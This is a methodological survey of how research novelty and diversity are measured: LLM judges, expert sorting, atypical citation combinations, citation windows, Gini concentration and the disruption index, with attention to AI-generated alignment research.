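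Training on the ratings themselves worked better. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. Versions trained on a single field picked the hypothesis rated more novel in 69% of pairs in biology and 64% in social science. Both figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, but those reviewers judged different material on different criteria, so the comparison is loose. A model trained this way learns the raters' tastes as well as their knowledge.

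Language-model judges may also be biased in favour of AI writing. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) compared research questions generated by models with questions taken from real papers. Language-model judges gave the generated questions high scores for originality, for being non-obvious and for addressing a gap when rating them one at a time, and favoured them even more strongly when comparing the two kinds directly. Human experts preferred the questions from the papers, which they found broader and less obvious.

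*Is this Idea Novel?* found that models judging 1,381 ideas gave reasons similar to the experts' but considerably different novelty scores. A sensible-sounding explanation is therefore weak evidence that the score beside it is right. The benchmark took its correct answers from ICLR reviewers' novelty ratings, as Liu and Zhai point out, so some of the difference may come from the influence of quality on those ratings.

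Systems that imitate how reviewers work get stronger results. *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”* (2025) describes one that checks a paper's claims separately against related work. On 182 submissions to ICLR 2025, it agreed with human reviewers' conclusions about novelty 75.3% of the time, and its reasoning matched theirs 86.5% of the time. The 75.3% is hard to interpret without knowing how often reviewers reached each conclusion. If they had found 70% of the submissions insufficiently novel, a system that always gave that verdict would agree 70% of the time.

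Judges may also respond to what authors say about their own work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 journal articles submitted to the UK's national research assessment. Articles whose abstracts contained any of 282 three-word phrases claiming novelty had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four broad groups of disciplines. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigour.

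Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's rankings with the average quality score of each article's department, and abstracts with novelty claims tended to rank better under ChatGPT. They don't conclude that the claims caused the higher scores. The scores could be accurate, since researchers with original work have more reason to claim originality. To test whether the claims raise scores, researchers could add one to a random half of the abstracts, leave everything else unchanged and compare the scores.

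For now, a language model can usefully replace an expert on narrow tasks, such as checking whether a particular earlier paper describes the same method. Its general novelty scores are much less trustworthy, especially for ideas that also come from a language model, because it may give higher scores to the kind of idea that such models tend to produce.

### Asking experts about a set

Suppose a laboratory sends 40 proposals from its AI agents to 40 experts, one each, and all 40 describe the same new method for reducing flattery in chatbots. Every expert could correctly rate the proposal 8 out of 10 for novelty. The average would then be 8, the same as for 40 different methods that each deserved an 8. Adding raters would make the average more precise but would not reveal the repetition.

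Giving all 40 proposals to one expert helps only if the rating form includes questions about the proposals as a group. An expert who reads the same method for the fifth time may give it an 8 again because it is still new compared with the literature, or a 2 because it repeats the previous four proposals. An ordinary rating form doesn't specify whether to compare a proposal with the literature or with the other proposals.

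The large studies also reduced repetition before experts rated the ideas. Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their 4,000 ideas per topic before choosing the proposals that reviewers saw. Bao and colleagues found that models without extended reasoning proposed very similar hypotheses for the same paper, but they sent each author the five that differed most to avoid near-copies. Both choices make sense for rating single ideas, but they mean that a generator could repeat itself heavily without lowering its novelty ratings.

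Researchers could measure diversity by asking experts to group proposals that share the same basic approach. For example, an expert might receive 20 proposals on one problem, ten by people and ten by AI agents, all rewritten in one style and shuffled, and sort them without knowing who wrote each one. The researchers would then calculate the effective number of approaches separately for the human and AI proposals.

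Mixing the human and AI proposals matters because experts differ in how finely they sort, and an expert who sorts both kinds together applies one standard to all of them. Suppose one expert sorts the ten AI proposals into groups of five, three and two, and a second does the same but splits the group of five into three and two. The effective number of groups is 2.8 for the first expert and 3.9 for the second, although they agree about 39 of the 45 pairs of proposals. If different experts sorted the human and AI proposals, a gap of that size could come from the experts alone.

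Before reading any proposals, experts could also list the approaches they expect to see. Comparing this list with the groups would show which expected approaches nobody proposed, which the effective number can't show. The list would leave out approaches that the experts hadn't thought of either, so it should come from several people with different backgrounds.

The main drawback is reading time. At the 32 minutes that Si and colleagues' reviewers spent on each proposal, 20 proposals would take more than ten hours. Short summaries would be quicker to sort but could leave out the detail that distinguishes two methods. The researchers could check for this by asking experts to read a few pairs in full and seeing whether the experts change their groupings. The researchers could also add a reworded copy of one proposal to the pile. An expert who puts the copy in a different group from the original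 is probably sorting by wording.

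## Unusual combinations of cited sources

A paper's reference list is a public record of the knowledge behind it, and databases hold these lists for millions of papers. Several novelty scores use them to apply an old theory of creativity, that new work joins pieces of knowledge people rarely join. The scores don't take the paper's own content into account. They treat each journal as a body of knowledge and look for atypical combinations, meaning pairs of cited sources that appear together less often than chance would predict.

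### Journal pairs and chance

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, scored 17.9 million articles indexed in the Web of Science. They listed every pair of references in each paper, replaced each reference with its journal, and counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers published in the same year.

Raw counts would mislead, because two popular journals often appear together simply because everyone cites them. Uzzi and colleagues therefore estimated how often each pair would occur by chance. A program repeatedly swapped citation links between papers until the links were random, except that each paper kept its number of references, its number of citations and the distribution of both over time. Repeating this gave a range of chance counts for each pair of journals, and a z-score compares the real count with that range:

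z = (observed count − average count in the randomised networks) / standard deviation of the randomised counts

If a pair occurs 60 times, and the randomised networks average 40 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 4. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 when paired with *Experientia*, a conventional combination, and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper's z-scores, one for each pair, with two numbers. The median shows how conventional the paper's combinations typically are. The 10th percentile, below which the lowest tenth of the scores fall, shows whether the paper also contains some unusual combinations. Most papers were highly conventional. Fewer than 4% had a median below zero, while about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero.

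They then counted "hits", papers among the 5% most cited in their first eight years. The table shows the number of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000.

| | 10th percentile below zero | 10th percentile above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the upper half of all papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Median in the lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

Papers that added a few unusual pairs to a very conventional base were almost twice as likely as the average paper to become hits. The pattern held in other decades and was similar across 243 fields. But this relates the scores to citations, and a paper can be highly cited without being novel. A high median may also reflect a large, busy field with many potential citers.

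Z-scores are also hard to compare over time, because they grow with the amount of data. If every count in the example were ten times larger, the pair would still occur 1.5 times as often as chance predicts, but z would rise from 4 to about 12.6. The typical paper's median z-score rose from 69.0 in the 1980s to 99.5 in the 1990s. Some of that rise could come from growth in the index rather than from science becoming more conventional.

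### A simpler ratio

Randomising millions of citations takes a lot of computing. Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, replaced it with a ratio for journals i and j:

commonness = (Nᵢⱼ × N) / (Nᵢ × Nⱼ)

The commonness of a pair of journals is Nᵢⱼ × N / (Nᵢ × Nⱼ), where Nᵢⱼ is the number of reference pairs that join the two journals in a year's papers, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of pairs that include each journal, and N is the number of all pairs. If 20 pairs join two journals that appear in 5,000 and 10,000 of a year's 1,000,000 pairs, their commonness is 20 × 1,000,000 / (5,000 × 10,000) = 0.4, so the combination occurs less often than expected by chance.

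The gap is smaller than 0.4 suggests, though. Random pairing would put the second journal next to the first about 25 times, not the 50 that the formula implies, because a million pairs have two million places and the second journal fills only 10,000 of them. With the formula as Lee and colleagues write it, a commonness of about 0.5 therefore corresponds to chance. The error is nearly the same for most pairs, so it should hardly affect how papers rank.

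To score a paper, Lee and colleagues take the 10th percentile of its commonness values and reverse its direction with a logarithm:

novelty = −ln(10th percentile of commonness)

A 10th percentile of 0.4 gives a novelty of 0.92. The ratio would stay the same if all the counts grew tenfold, so it is easier to compare across years than a z-score.

Because the ratio uses papers from the same year, it also responds to crowding. If authors cited the same two journals together 180 more times that year, the pair's commonness would rise from 0.4 to about 3.8, and papers that relied on that pair would score as less novel. This could help detect narrowing in research, but only when researchers crowd into the same pairs of journals.

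### First-time pairs

A rare combination may still be decades old. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counts only pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and weights each pair by how difficult it was to make. It treats a pair as easy if other papers often cite each of the two journals alongside the same third journals.

In their illustration, journals J1 and J2 have never appeared in the same reference list. Over the previous three years, papers cited J1 three times with J3, never with J4 and five times with J5. They cited J2 six times with J3, twice with J4 and three times with J5. The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 0, 5) and (6, 2, 3) is 33 / (5.83 × 7) = 0.81. The difficulty of the new pair is 1 minus this similarity, or 0.19. Two journals that had not been cited with any of the same journals in that period would have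 a difficulty of 1. A paper's score is the sum of the difficulties of its new pairs.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan exclude trivial combinations by ignoring the less-cited half of journals and counting a new pair only if another paper uses it within the next three years. Because of the reuse requirement, the score is unavailable at publication. The score also partly measures influence, since it leaves out new pairs that nobody repeats.

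They applied the score to 661,643 articles from 2001. Of these, 89% made no new combination and scored zero, and most of the others made only one. Articles in the top 1% of their field for novelty had 57% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% after 15 years than articles that scored zero, although recognition came slowly. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth rather than the middle.

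Wang, Veugelers and Stephan illustrate the score with a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who built a slicing device into an electron microscope to photograph a block of tissue layer by layer. The paper cites 19 indexed journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, and together they scored 5.79, enough for the top 1% of the field. The high score seems right, because the method combined existing tools in a new way. But all nine pairs include *Nature Materials*, and without it the paper would have scored zero. That journal had started only in 2002, so some of the pairs may have been new mainly because the journal was.

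### Tests against expert tags

In *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) compared these scores with expert opinion. They used F1000Prime, a service where experts recommend biomedical papers, rate them with stars and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". For 23,206 papers from 2013 to 2015, they estimated how much the expected number of each tag changed when a score rose by one standard deviation. The table gives the percentage changes for six of the nine tags.

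| Tag | Expected change | Lee and colleagues' ratio | First-time pairs | Experts' star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Rise | +17.7 | +1.6 | +28.5 |
| New finding | Rise | +7.5 | −3.9 | +26.7 |
| Novel drug target | Rise | +58.8 | −4.1 | +32.8 |
| Technical advance | Rise | +28.8 | −0.1 | +30.8 |
| Confirmation | Fall | −13.5 | −0.7 | +14.9 |
| Negative or null results | Fall | −19.9 | −4.8 | +11.1 |

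The ratio moved in the expected direction for every tag, and Bornmann and colleagues recommend it. They question the score for first-time pairs, which was lower for papers with new findings or novel drug targets.

The star ratings make the result for the ratio more convincing. They rose with every tag, including "confirmation", as a measure of general quality should. The ratio fell for confirmations, so it was not just a measure of quality.

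Still, the ratio is of little use for judging any one paper. By a standard measure of fit, the models explained less than 3% of the variation in each tag, and only 0.33% for "new finding". Papers tagged "controversial", which challenge established views, had lower scores, so the ratio may miss such originality. Its large effect for drug targets could partly reflect subject matter, since a paper proposing a drug target probably cites both pharmacology and cell biology.

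The evidence against first-time pairs is weaker than it seems, because some of the scores were probably miscalculated. Each pair adds a difficulty between 0 and 1, so the score can't be negative, yet Bornmann and colleagues report a minimum of −152.86. However, the results were no better when they sorted papers into three groups (no new pairs, some, and the top 1%), which should limit the influence of extreme values.

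*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* tested Uzzi and colleagues' original z-score, which Bornmann and colleagues did not, on *PLoS ONE* articles with the same kind of tags. The z-score clearly matched expectations only for drug targets, and for new findings the result was the opposite of what was expected. The ratio also agreed better than the z-score with authors' reports about their own papers in Shibayama and colleagues' survey.

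### Distances between subject terms

*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* proposes a score that uses MeSH terms instead of journals. These are the standard subject labels that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. For every pair of terms on a paper, the method calculates three cosine distances. The network distance is based on which terms appear together across 24 million articles, the semantic distance on a language model's embeddings, and the hierarchical distance on the terms' positions in the library's tree of subjects. The method then takes a weighted average of the three, with weights of 0.750, 0.073 and 0.177 respectively.

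The 10% of all pairs that are farthest apart count as novel, and a paper's score is the share of its pairs that are novel. A paper with three terms has three pairs, so if one is novel, the score is 1/3.

Papers that experts had tagged as novel averaged 0.138, and untagged papers from the same journal issue and discipline averaged 0.135. The gap was larger for papers tagged as presenting an interesting hypothesis (0.157 against 0.135). The study drew the comparison group five times and pooled the results. Each tagged paper therefore appears five times in the regressions, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

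The network distance also uses articles published up to 2019 to score papers from 2007 to 2015. If a 2008 paper joined two distant subjects and many others followed, the subjects would look close, and the paper's success would lower its score.

### Novelty or interdisciplinarity

A paper that cites several fields tends to have unusual pairs of cited sources whether or not its idea is new. In *New and atypical combinations*, Fontana, Iori and colleagues (2020) tested scores for atypicality and for first-time combinations against papers connected to Nobel prizes, milestone papers chosen by the American Physical Society, and established measures of interdisciplinarity. They found that atypicality overlaps with interdisciplinarity, and that first-time combinations are poor at distinguishing novel papers from others. They conclude that policy evidence based on such scores needs to be reassessed.

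Data from the scores' developers support the same conclusion. In about 96% of the new journal pairs that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found, the two journals share no subject category. In Lee and colleagues' survey of 1,493 research projects, teams with members from more fields produced papers with higher novelty scores. Such teams may have more original ideas or may just cite more widely.

Many links between fields are routine, so the overlap is only partial. Fewer than 8% of the cross-disciplinary pairs in the 2001 articles were new, and in Uzzi and colleagues' data for the 1990s, only 40.1% of such pairs were less common than expected by chance.

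Suppose one alignment paper reports a chatbot's answers to a standard personality questionnaire and cites psychology journals, while another introduces a new training method and cites only machine-learning papers. The questionnaire paper would probably score higher for novelty, even if ten earlier papers had done the same thing.

This matters when researchers use the scores to study the effects of AI. Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) found in *Deep Learning in Science* that health-science papers that used deep learning, a type of machine learning, tended to have lower combination scores. They interpret this to mean that researchers used the method mainly within existing domains, which seems safer than concluding that the papers had fewer new ideas.

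### Reference lists in alignment research

All reference-based scores assume that the cited sources shaped the idea. Bornmann and colleagues cite an interview study that casts doubt on this. In it, researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, traced their ideas mostly to practical problems and conversations with colleagues. They used references largely to place the idea in its field.

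Alignment research poses another problem because researchers publish many of their ideas as posts on forums such as LessWrong, often with a few links and no formal references. A score needs at least two cited sources. Even in the Web of Science, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan had to drop 16% of the 2001 articles, those that cited fewer than two indexed journals.

*Novelpy* (2022), which describes a software package for calculating such scores, notes that they can also be applied to web pages, and to keywords instead of references. An analyst could therefore treat a post's links as its references and the linked websites as journals. But a post may link to a definition, a news story and its author's previous post even if none of them contributed to its idea.

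Many of the works cited in formal alignment papers are preprints on arXiv, a server that hosts papers from many fields and is not a journal. Suppose a paper has 30 references, 24 of them to arXiv. If the analyst treats arXiv as a journal, 276 of the 435 pairs (63%) join arXiv to itself, and these pairs give no information about which subjects the paper combines. If the analyst drops the preprints, only 15 pairs remain, and the 10th percentile depends on one or two of them. The same work may also appear as a preprint in one list and as a conference paper in another. Measuring the distance between the texts of the cited papers, as one indicator in Shibayama and colleagues' comparison does, would avoid these problems.

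A young literature also has too few papers to estimate reliably how often two sources would be cited together by chance. For example, two new workshops might appear in 100 and 50 of the 50,000 reference pairs in a small collection in one year. If one paper cites both, and no paper has done so before, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a commonness of 1 × 50,000 / (100 × 50) = 10, because the count includes the paper's own pair. A first-ever combination would therefore score as far more common than chance, and a second such paper would nearly double the figure.

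Lee and colleagues checked their results by pooling three years of papers and by excluding the least-cited quarter of journals. Either change would help here, but excluding small venues could remove much of what is distinctive about alignment research. Another option is to estimate the rate expected by chance from all of science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calculates the ratio from every outlet in OpenAlex and marks the top 10% of papers in each field as novel. It uses the OECD's list of fields because some of OpenAlex's own fields are too sparse. This would make the counts steadier, but most alignment papers would be ranked against the rest of computer science, and the ratio would still miss new combinations within one conference.

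AI tools can cite sources that had nothing to do with the idea, and two such citations can make an ordinary paper look atypical. For example, if a paper has 20 references from journals that often appear together and a chatbot adds one irrelevant reference from a distant field, 20 of the 210 pairs (9.5%) are unusual, and the 10th percentile falls just outside them. With two such references, 41 of the 231 pairs (18%) are unusual, and the 10th percentile falls among them.

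*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) compared reading lists from mid-2025 chatbots with a human expert's and found many irrelevant suggestions. Of the roughly 325 papers that Gemini suggested, 157 were irrelevant, while a research mode of ChatGPT suggested only 20 irrelevant ones. Among the 641 references that only the AI tools found, 3% did not exist and 64% had errors in their details. An error in the journal's name puts the citation in the wrong journal pair. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, and careful authors remove irrelevant suggestions, so irrelevant and incorrect citations should be less common in published papers.

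AI tools could also lower a field's average score. If many researchers use the same assistant and it recommends the same well-known papers to all of them, their reference lists will look more conventional even if their ideas are as varied as before.

Researchers could estimate both effects with a test that changes a paper's references but not its ideas. They could take published alignment papers, ask an AI tool for ten more references for each, and recalculate the scores. They could also ask authors to mark the sources their method builds on, and score only those.

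## Later citation counts

Reference lists also provide the most common measure of research, the number of later papers that cite a work. Researchers often test a novelty score by checking whether high-scoring papers go on to collect many citations, as Uzzi and colleagues did with their "hits". But a citation count involves no comparison with earlier work. Citations also take years to accumulate and depend on several things besides novelty.

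### What a citation registers

Authors cite some papers because they built on them, and others to give background or make an argument more convincing. In *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019) reviewed 41 studies of citations and found that authors cite for both scientific and non-scientific reasons. In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced the research choices in their own papers. The authors reported that 54% of the 17,154 references had only a minor or very minor influence, such as prompting an extra sentence in the discussion.

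Citations to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect real influence. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence was 6.2% if the cited paper had one citation and 15.6% if it had 1,000.

A paper's citation count can also affect how good and how novel people think it is. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed a random group of respondents how often each reference had been cited. This lowered their ratings of overall quality and novelty for papers in the less-cited half of their field. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) argues that a paper probably becomes more useful for persuading readers as its count rises, so an early lead in citations may grow by itself.

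Counts also depend on the field. According to Waltman (2015), in *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators*, biochemistry papers receive roughly ten times as many citations as mathematics papers. Analysts correct for this by dividing a paper's citations, c, by the average for papers from the same field and year, e:

normalised citation score = c / e

A 2005 paper with 25 citations scores 0.63 if papers from its field and year average 40, while a 2010 paper with 10 citations scores 2 if the average for its field and year is 5.

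The score depends on how broadly the analyst defines the field. Suppose half of all alignment papers are about detecting deception and average 30 citations, while the rest average 10. A deception paper with 24 citations scores 0.8 against its own topic and 1.2 against all alignment research. Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *Field normalization of scientometric indicators*, argue that there is no objective rule for choosing the field. Topics within a field differ in how often their papers are cited, and correcting for ever finer differences would eventually remove all the variation the score is meant to measure.

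### How long to wait

The citation window, the number of years after publication during which citations are counted, determines how soon papers can be judged by their citations. A three-year count for a paper published at the end of 2026 won't be available until the end of 2029. Comparing papers from 2021 and 2026 with a five-year window means waiting until the end of 2031.

A short citation window seems to be enough for most papers. In *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2011) ranked Italian scientific publications from 2001 by their citations at the end of each year and compared these rankings with the ranking at the end of 2008. By the end of 2003, the correlation was 0.79 in applied mathematics and at least 0.85 in the seven other subjects they list. They consider two or three years sufficient outside mathematics. The rankings agree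 partly because the 2008 totals include the earlier citations.

Novel papers take longer to become highly cited. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan tracked the 2001 articles in their sample for 15 years and identified which were among the 1% most cited in their field after each year. They called a paper highly novel if its score for first-time journal pairs was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but a lower score. The table compares each group's odds of being among the 1% most cited with those of papers that had no new pairs. The estimates control for field, number of authors, number of references and international collaboration.

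| Citation window | Highly novel papers | Moderately novel papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −27% | −24% |
| 2 years | −25% | −19% |
| 3 years | −3% (not significant) | −10% |
| 4 years | +15% | −7% |
| 5 years | +17% | −4% (not significant) |
| 10 years | +43% | +9% |
| 15 years | +57% | +13% |

When citations are counted over two years, novelty seems to reduce a paper's chance of being very highly cited, but over ten years it seems to increase that chance. Funders and hiring committees often use citation windows of two or three years, which is why Wang, Veugelers and Stephan describe the standard indicators as biased against novelty. The journals that published highly novel papers also had impact factors about 17% lower than those that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of recent citations to papers it published in the previous two years. Weaker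 journals don't fully explain the delay in citations, because novel papers in high-impact journals also gained recognition slowly.

Much of highly novel papers' eventual success came from other fields. They had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from outside their field, but no significant advantage within it. Citations from outside take longer to arrive. Since scores based on journal pairs partly measure interdisciplinarity, some of the delay may apply to any paper that interests readers in other fields, whether or not its idea is new. But highly novel papers were also less likely to be top cited within their own field for the first seven years, so slow diffusion between fields does not fully explain the delay.

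Novel papers also had more variable results. Over 15 years, highly novel papers received 16% more citations on average, and their dispersion was 18% higher. Dispersion here is a number in the statistical model that determines how widely counts vary:

variance = mean + dispersion × mean²

If ordinary papers average 20 citations with a dispersion of 1 (a standard deviation of 20.5), highly novel papers would average about 23 with a standard deviation of about 25.6. The two distributions would overlap almost entirely, so a paper's citation count is weak evidence of whether it was novel. The 57% advantage raises a 1% chance of reaching the top to only about 1.6%.

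Recognition can take much longer than 15 years. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which was recognised only after about 34 years. Such long delays are rare. Short citation windows also favour papers whose popularity fades quickly. *Is scientific literature subject to a sell-by-date?* (2009) sorted papers by how their citations were spread over time. With a three-year window, the "flashes in the pan" had the highest normalised scores, while papers with delayed recognition scored below the average for their field.

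### Predicting citations

One way to avoid waiting for citations is to train a model to predict them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained SciJudge on 720,341 pairs of papers matched by field and date. The model reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, predicts which has more citations, and is rewarded if it is right.

The most accurate version was right for 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. An answer counted as right only if the model chose the correct paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. On papers published in 2025, after the period covered by the training data, it scored 83.1%. It also improved on pairs matched more closely by topic, so it must have learned more than which topics are popular.

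Those 2025 papers had been out for less than two years, a period in which Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found novel papers at a disadvantage. SciJudge could therefore predict early citation counts well and still undervalue ideas that take a decade to catch on. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first, and they list better recognition of distinctive and diverse ideas as future work.

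They also used a small version of SciJudge to train an idea generator. For each recent, highly cited paper, the generator proposes several follow-up ideas, SciJudge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This reward doesn't penalise repetition. Suppose five of eight proposals are near-copies of one fashionable idea that SciJudge ranks above the other three. Each copy beats those three and, on average, half of the other four copies, so it wins 71% of its comparisons, while the other three ideas win 14% on average. Training would then make the fashionable idea even more common.

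*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) used SciJudge to evaluate AI-generated research proposals. The system that wrote them was given only the titles of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. SciJudge compared each proposal with a reference proposal that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the project's abstract, reports and related papers. The main version of the system won 29.9% of these comparisons, compared with 0.5% for the untrained model it started from.

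Kargupta and colleagues also tried rewarding the intermediate reasoning steps as well as the final proposal. With this change, another language model that compared the proposals with related papers judged them more original than the references 61.6% of the time, up from 56.3%. The win rate for predicted citations fell from 29.9% to 26.2%, and the effective number of idea types fell from 6.6 to 6.0 out of seven. None of these measures can substitute for the others, since originality rose while predicted impact and diversity fell.

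### Scoring by later uptake

Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) compares AI ideas with what researchers published afterwards. Jiang had a language model generate 200 ideas on ten AI topics, one of which was alignment and safety. For half of them, the model could retrieve papers from before June 2023. For the other half, it received only the topic. A program then compared each idea with 27,589 papers published between June 2023 and December 2025, and matched it with up to 20 that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Each paper p has an impact score:

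h(p) = 0.6 × normalised citations + 0.4 × (1 if it appeared at a top conference, otherwise 0)

An idea's score is the highest h among its matches, or 0 if it has none. Here, normalised citations run from 0 for the least cited paper in the collection to 1 for the most cited.

Ideas generated with retrieved papers had a mean score of 0.297 and a median of 0.403, while the other ideas had a mean of 0.119. The median almost certainly consists of 0.4 for a match with a top-conference paper and 0.003 for citations. A few papers have enormous citation counts, so the normalised count of a typical paper is close to zero. In practice, the score mostly depends on whether an idea resembles at least one paper from a top conference.

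This favours crowded topics. If each matching paper independently has a 20% chance of having appeared at a top conference, an idea with one match has a 20% chance of scoring at least 0.4, and an idea with nine matches has an 87% chance. An idea that nobody pursued scores 0, whether it was bad, vague or too unusual for researchers to take up within 30 months.

Among the ideas generated with retrieved papers, those that a language-model judge rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that such judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, since many of the ideas that failed to match were grand but vague. But a perfect novelty judge could also produce a negative correlation, because the ideas furthest from existing work are probably less likely to resemble what the field publishes next. Jiang acknowledges this "conformity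 bias" and accepts it in order to measure how well ideas anticipate research trends.

Another problem is that some of the work the model seemed to predict may have been in its training data, which ran to December 2023, six months after the cutoff for the retrieved papers. One of Jiang's examples of success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators that appeared in August 2023. A stricter test would use only papers published after the training data ended, but it would still take until June 2029 to score an idea generated in December 2026 over a 30-month window.

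Both methods can help identify ideas that the field is likely to welcome. They are badly suited to detecting a narrowing in the range of ideas, because a system that always proposed the next obvious step in the most popular topic could do well on both.

### Concentration of citations

Citations can also describe a whole set of papers, through the share that goes to the most cited few. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises the whole distribution. It is 0 when every paper has the same count and close to 1 when a single paper in a large set has all the citations. For n papers with counts c₁ to cₙ,

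Gini = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all pairs) / (n × total citations)

If five papers receive 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 citations, the top paper has 27% of the total and the Gini coefficient is 20 / (5 × 30) = 0.13. If the same 30 citations are split 14, 12, 3, 1 and 0, the top paper has 47% and the Gini is 0.52.

Citation concentration measures how evenly attention is spread, which can differ from how diverse the ideas are. Citations can be concentrated even in a varied field if every team cites the same dataset. A hundred papers that repeat one idea have a Gini coefficient of 0 if they are cited equally often.

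The Gini coefficient also depends on the average number of citations per paper. If every paper were equally likely to receive each citation, chance alone would give a Gini of about 0.52 when papers average one citation and 0.18 when they average ten. Recent papers have had less time to be cited, so their citations look more unequally distributed than those of older papers. Comparisons over time therefore need the same citation window and similar average counts.

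Average counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, because they may rise when a field narrows. If a field publishes 100 papers a year, spread evenly over ten topics, only 30 papers from the last three years share a given paper's topic. Each paper has 30 references and might cite five of those recent papers, with the rest of its references going to older work and other fields. If everyone moves to a single topic, 300 recent papers are relevant, and each new paper might cite 15 of them. The average paper then collects 15 citations in its first three years instead of five, even though the field has narrowed from ten topics to one.

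Normalising by field and year removes this rise but does not show the narrowing, because the average normalised score of all papers in a field is always 1. If the analyst normalises against a broader field, such as computer science, the crowded field seems to have become more successful. For the same reason, scientists who use AI could receive more citations even as the range of research narrows.

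## The disruption index

The score now called the disruption index, or CD index (for consolidation and disruption), separates papers that make earlier work unnecessary from papers that later authors always cite alongside that earlier work, even when both have the same citation count. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed it in 2017 while studying patents. According to *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023), they wanted to distinguish inventions that challenge the existing order from inventions that reinforce it.

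### Three counts

The index depends on which later papers cite a work and on what else those papers cite. Let nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and nₖ the number that cite at least one of the references but not the work. Then

disruption index = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Scores run from −1 to 1. A high score is supposed to mean that the work replaced its sources, since later authors cite it without citing them. A negative score is supposed to mean that the work consolidated existing knowledge, since later authors still cite its sources too.

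Suppose a paper on chatbot flattery cites ten earlier works. Six later papers cite it without citing any of the ten, three cite both it and at least one of the ten, and eleven cite at least one of the ten but not the paper itself. Its score is (6 − 3) / 20 = 0.15. The table shows how the score changes with the counts.

| Situation | nᵢ | nⱼ | nₖ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper as described | 6 | 3 | 11 | 0.15 |
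| Thirty more papers cite the earlier works | 6 | 3 | 41 | 0.06 |
| The database has lost the paper's reference list | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A consolidating paper | 3 | 6 | 11 | −0.15 |
| The same, with thirty more papers citing the earlier works | 3 | 6 | 41 | −0.06 |

In the second row, the same papers cite the work as before, but its score has fallen by more than half. This could happen because one of the ten references is a popular dataset. An author could raise a paper's score by leaving out its most famous source. Leibel and Bornmann also point out an inconsistency, which the last two rows illustrate. Extra citations to the earlier works make a disruptive paper look less disruptive but a consolidating paper look less consolidating.

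The third row matters most for the history of the index. If a database lists no references for a paper, every later paper that cites it counts towards nᵢ, because there are no listed references for citing papers to share. A single citation then gives the paper the maximum score.

### Variants

One way to fix the first problem is to drop nₖ. The example then scores 3/9 = 0.33, no matter how often other papers cite the earlier works.

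Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019), in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?*, changed nⱼ instead. In their DI₅ variant, a later paper counts towards nⱼ only if it cites at least five of the work's references, because sharing one well-known source is weak evidence of dependence on the older work. If the three papers in the example share one, two and six references with the work, only the last still counts towards nⱼ, and the score is (6 − 1) / (6 + 1 + 11) = 0.28. A related measure, the dependency indicator, is the average number of references that a citing paper shares with the work, here 9/9 = 1. Lower values mean more disruption.

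The flattery paper can therefore score 0.15, 0.33 or 0.28, and comparing studies makes sense only if they use the same variant. Leibel and Bornmann found in their review that DI₅ agrees better with outside judgements than the original index does. They advise choosing a variant deliberately and want more validation before anyone uses these scores to evaluate research.

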